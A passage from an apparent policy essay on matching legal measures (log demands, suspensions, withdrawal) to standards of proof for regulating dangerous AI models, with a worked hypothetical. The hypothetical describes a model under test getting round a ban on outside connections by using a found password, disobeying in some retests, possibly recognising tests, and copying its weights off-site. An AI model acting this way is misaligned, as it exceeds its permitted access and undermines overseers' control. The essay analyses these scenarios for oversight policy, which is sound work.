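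Bostrom describes a possible system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI systems analyse the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Alternatively, governments might lock up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city, according to some set of unreliable indicators. He thinks that once a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

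He does not recommend any of this. He leaves open whether a black ball exists, and he warns that total surveillance could entrench a despot or make people afraid to say anything unusual. His conditional argument is hard to refute. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions its premises instead, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that technological development need not continue regardless.

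Kaplan's 1 per cent threshold is also harder to meet than it sounds. If one person in a million is a plotter, indicators no better than the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide would lead the police to jail roughly 333,000 harmless people for each plotter. His formula would still justify jailing them if the city were large enough and the detention short enough.

Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner, criminal law scholars at Oxford, directed the university's *Preventive Justice Project*, which asked whether the protections people have under criminal law should apply equally to preventive powers. Their book *Preventive Justice* (2014) accepts that the state has a duty to protect people, but says it also has a duty of justice, which requires respect for individual rights. In *Pre-crime and pre-punishment* (2010), Zedner doubts that officials can predict crime well enough to identify criminals in advance.

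Ashworth and Zedner's approach explains why very large stakes do not by themselves justify a restriction, since a person who has done no harm may still choose not to do any. Carvalho (2015), in his *Review of Preventive Justice*, objects that they mostly extend the principles of punishment to prevention without asking whether those principles are themselves flawed. For AI, the limits apply fully to a user or researcher but hardly at all to a model, which has no claim to be treated as a responsible person. A legislature can therefore follow Ashworth and Zedner on restrictions aimed at people and still allow quicker measures against software.

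### Triggers fixed in advance

Legislators can also decide beforehand that a certain test result will trigger a certain measure. Germany's COVID-19 curfew worked this way, and local infection figures triggered it. AI policy researchers call similar promises by developers "if-then commitments".

If a law names a trigger, such as a model breaking out of a sealed test, and requires the developer to disconnect any model that does this, officials need to prove only that the model broke out. That is a past event, so it can be proved to any standard. Lawmakers have already forecast that such a model is dangerous, and they defended that forecast in public before anyone knew whose model it would affect. That makes it harder to use the rule against a company for its opinions.

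Lawmakers can still choose the wrong trigger, and developers may train models to pass the chosen test. In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to be ready to replace the measure itself, not only adjust its level, as technology changes. A trigger that a developer can meet by expectation alone, like Anthropic's threshold for accelerating progress, also makes individual cases depend on a forecast again, which triggers are supposed to prevent.

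### When the stakes seem unlimited

Three requirements together can stop very large stakes from justifying any restriction under Kaplan's formula.

Officials should have to write down the causal path by which the model would lead to the harm, and the step at which the measure would stop it. This corrects the probability in the formula. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that someone will use an AI model to cause a disaster, and five companies sell equally capable models. Suspending one model removes at most a fifth of the risk. If nine in ten of its would-be attackers switched to another model, the suspension would remove about 2% of the risk, or one chance in 50,000. Writing down the path also gives the developer a specific step to dispute.

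Officials should also have to count the harms of the restriction, including deaths that the model might have prevented. Otherwise, supporters of a restriction can make the stakes on their side as large as they like while the stakes on the other side stay fixed. A judge need not calculate either total, but can ask whether officials considered both.

Neither requirement is enough if the harm is truly infinite, because even a one in 50,000 chance of it would then outweigh any finite harm from a restriction. The law therefore needs a cap that makes the harshest measures depend on proven facts, however high the claimed stakes. A cap may one day block an order that would have prevented a catastrophe, but it is worth accepting because no one has a method for telling a probability of one in a million from one in a billion for an event without precedent. An official who acts on such a figure is acting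 on a personal feeling about the danger, and the same feeling could apply to any number of models or people.

### A ladder of measures

The ladder below matches measures to standards of proof. It is a new synthesis of the older regimes and the rival theories, and no legislature has enacted it.

| Measure | What officials must prove | Standard of proof | Who decides, and for how long |
|---|---|---|---|
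| Make all large developers keep logs and report incidents | Nothing about any one developer; lawmakers publish their evidence for the rule | None; courts review whether the rule is reasonable | The legislature, for three years at a time |
| Order one developer to hand over incident records and disconnect a test system | The model may have acted outside its limits | Reasonable suspicion | Officials, once per incident, for 72 hours |
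| Read identified users' conversations | The conversations probably contain evidence of the danger | Probable cause | A judge, beforehand |
| Suspend one risky use of a model | The model broke its limits, and this use gives it a path to serious harm | Preponderance of the evidence | A judge, within 72 hours, for up to 30 days |
| Withdraw a model from everyone | The model can carry out the harmful steps on a stated path, its safeguards fail, and nothing milder would work | Clear and convincing evidence | A judge, beforehand unless there is no time, for up to 90 days |
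| Bar a named person from using, publishing or working on AI | This person has taken a step towards serious harm and will probably cause it unless restricted | Clear and convincing evidence | A judge, after a hearing, for up to 90 days |

The state bears the burden of proof throughout, and each renewal needs new evidence. The last two rows use the same standard of proof, but officials must prove different things. A model's abilities and the failure of its safeguards are present facts that testers can check. The finding about a person includes a forecast that he will probably do harm, which is much harder to establish. An order against publishing would also have to meet the stricter American rules on prior restraint.

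Under this ladder, Amazon's June report would have justified demanding Anthropic's records and perhaps, after a hearing, limiting how Fable 5 handled requests to find software flaws. It would not have justified withdrawing the model if, as Anthropic says, several weaker models could find the same flaws, since withdrawing it would then have blocked no path to harm.

### One incident over thirty days

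Suppose a university discovers that someone has entered one of its servers with a stolen password and copied files. The connection came from a closed test environment where a developer was trying out an AI model it also sells to the public. The developer says that an engineer left the connection open by mistake and that the model did nothing its instructions forbade.

At hour 0, the university's records prove that a break-in happened and where it came from, but not whether the model got round a barrier. Suppose officials put the chance of that at 30 per cent, because most similar alarms have turned out to be human mistakes. Federal judges on average associate that figure with reasonable suspicion. Officials can order the developer to preserve and hand over its logs and disconnect the test system for 72 hours, at no loss to customers. They cannot suspend the public service, because they know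 nothing yet about how the model behaves there. If the records also showed the model's weights being sent off-site, the same suspicion would justify cutting every connection to the computers that store them, since no later order could recall the copies.

**Day 3.** The logs show that the model read a message forbidding outside connections, searched the test computers, found the password in a file and used it. The developer replies that its instructions told the model to finish the task by any available means. Suppose this record is six times as likely if the model knowingly got round a barrier as if it did not. The odds that it did so rise from 30:70 to 180:70, a probability of 72 per cent. That meets the preponderance standard but falls just short of the 75 per cent that judges associate with clear and convincing evidence. If officials also showed how using the model as an agent with access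 to outside networks could lead to serious harm, a judge could suspend that use for 30 days. People could still use the model to answer questions. If the record were only three times as likely, the probability would be 56 per cent, and the judge might reasonably refuse the suspension.

By day 30, independent testers have rerun the task 200 times in a sealed copy of the environment, explicitly telling the model not to connect to outside systems. Suppose it disobeyed in 14 runs. That is clear and convincing evidence of the behaviour, and it puts the rate on this task between about 4 and 11 per cent. The judge can renew the suspension of agent use. Officials could have the model withdrawn from everyone only if further tests showed, for example, that it could also take control of hospital equipment and that customers could reconnect it to networks despite the order.

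Suppose instead that the model obeyed in all 200 runs. This rules out a disobedience rate above about 1.5 per cent on this task, unless the model recognised the test. Officials who suspect that it did may keep investigating, but the suspension ends because their suspicion does not prove danger.

Neither version justifies an order against a person. The engineer who left the password in the file made a mistake, and a researcher who wants to publish an account of the incident has taken no step towards harm. If the logs showed that someone had deliberately directed the model to break in, prosecutors could charge that person and prove the crime beyond reasonable doubt.

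### Objections to the ladder

The ladder may be too slow. It allows three days for logs and a month for tests, but a capable model could copy itself or damage other systems within an hour, and its developer might notice only afterwards. A judge on call can rule overnight, as judges already do for search warrants, but even that may be too late. General rules can help earlier by requiring developers to build reliable shutdown controls and seal their test systems before they begin, but they don't help with a model already running throughout a company when it first misbehaves. If such dangers are likely, the ladder requires the most proof when there is the least time to gather it, and Bostrom's supporters would say that no system of individual orders can cope.

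A second group of critics would call the ladder too permissive. Officials can use its lower measures on weak evidence, and might use one after another to avoid meeting the standard of proof for the higher ones, as happened with repeated psychiatric holds in Los Angeles County. The limit of one disconnection per incident helps only if officials cannot relabel one incident as several. Formal standards may also mean little in practice, as the Guantánamo cases suggest.

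The ladder also ranks measures by type, although the burdens they impose vary widely within a type. Suspending agent use for a month might inconvenience one company's few customers or stop software that thousands of hospitals rely on. A judge who followed the table mechanically would apply the same standard to both. Legislators could tell judges to demand more proof when more people depend on a model, but that would give the strongest protection to the most widely used models, which could also do the most damage if they went wrong.
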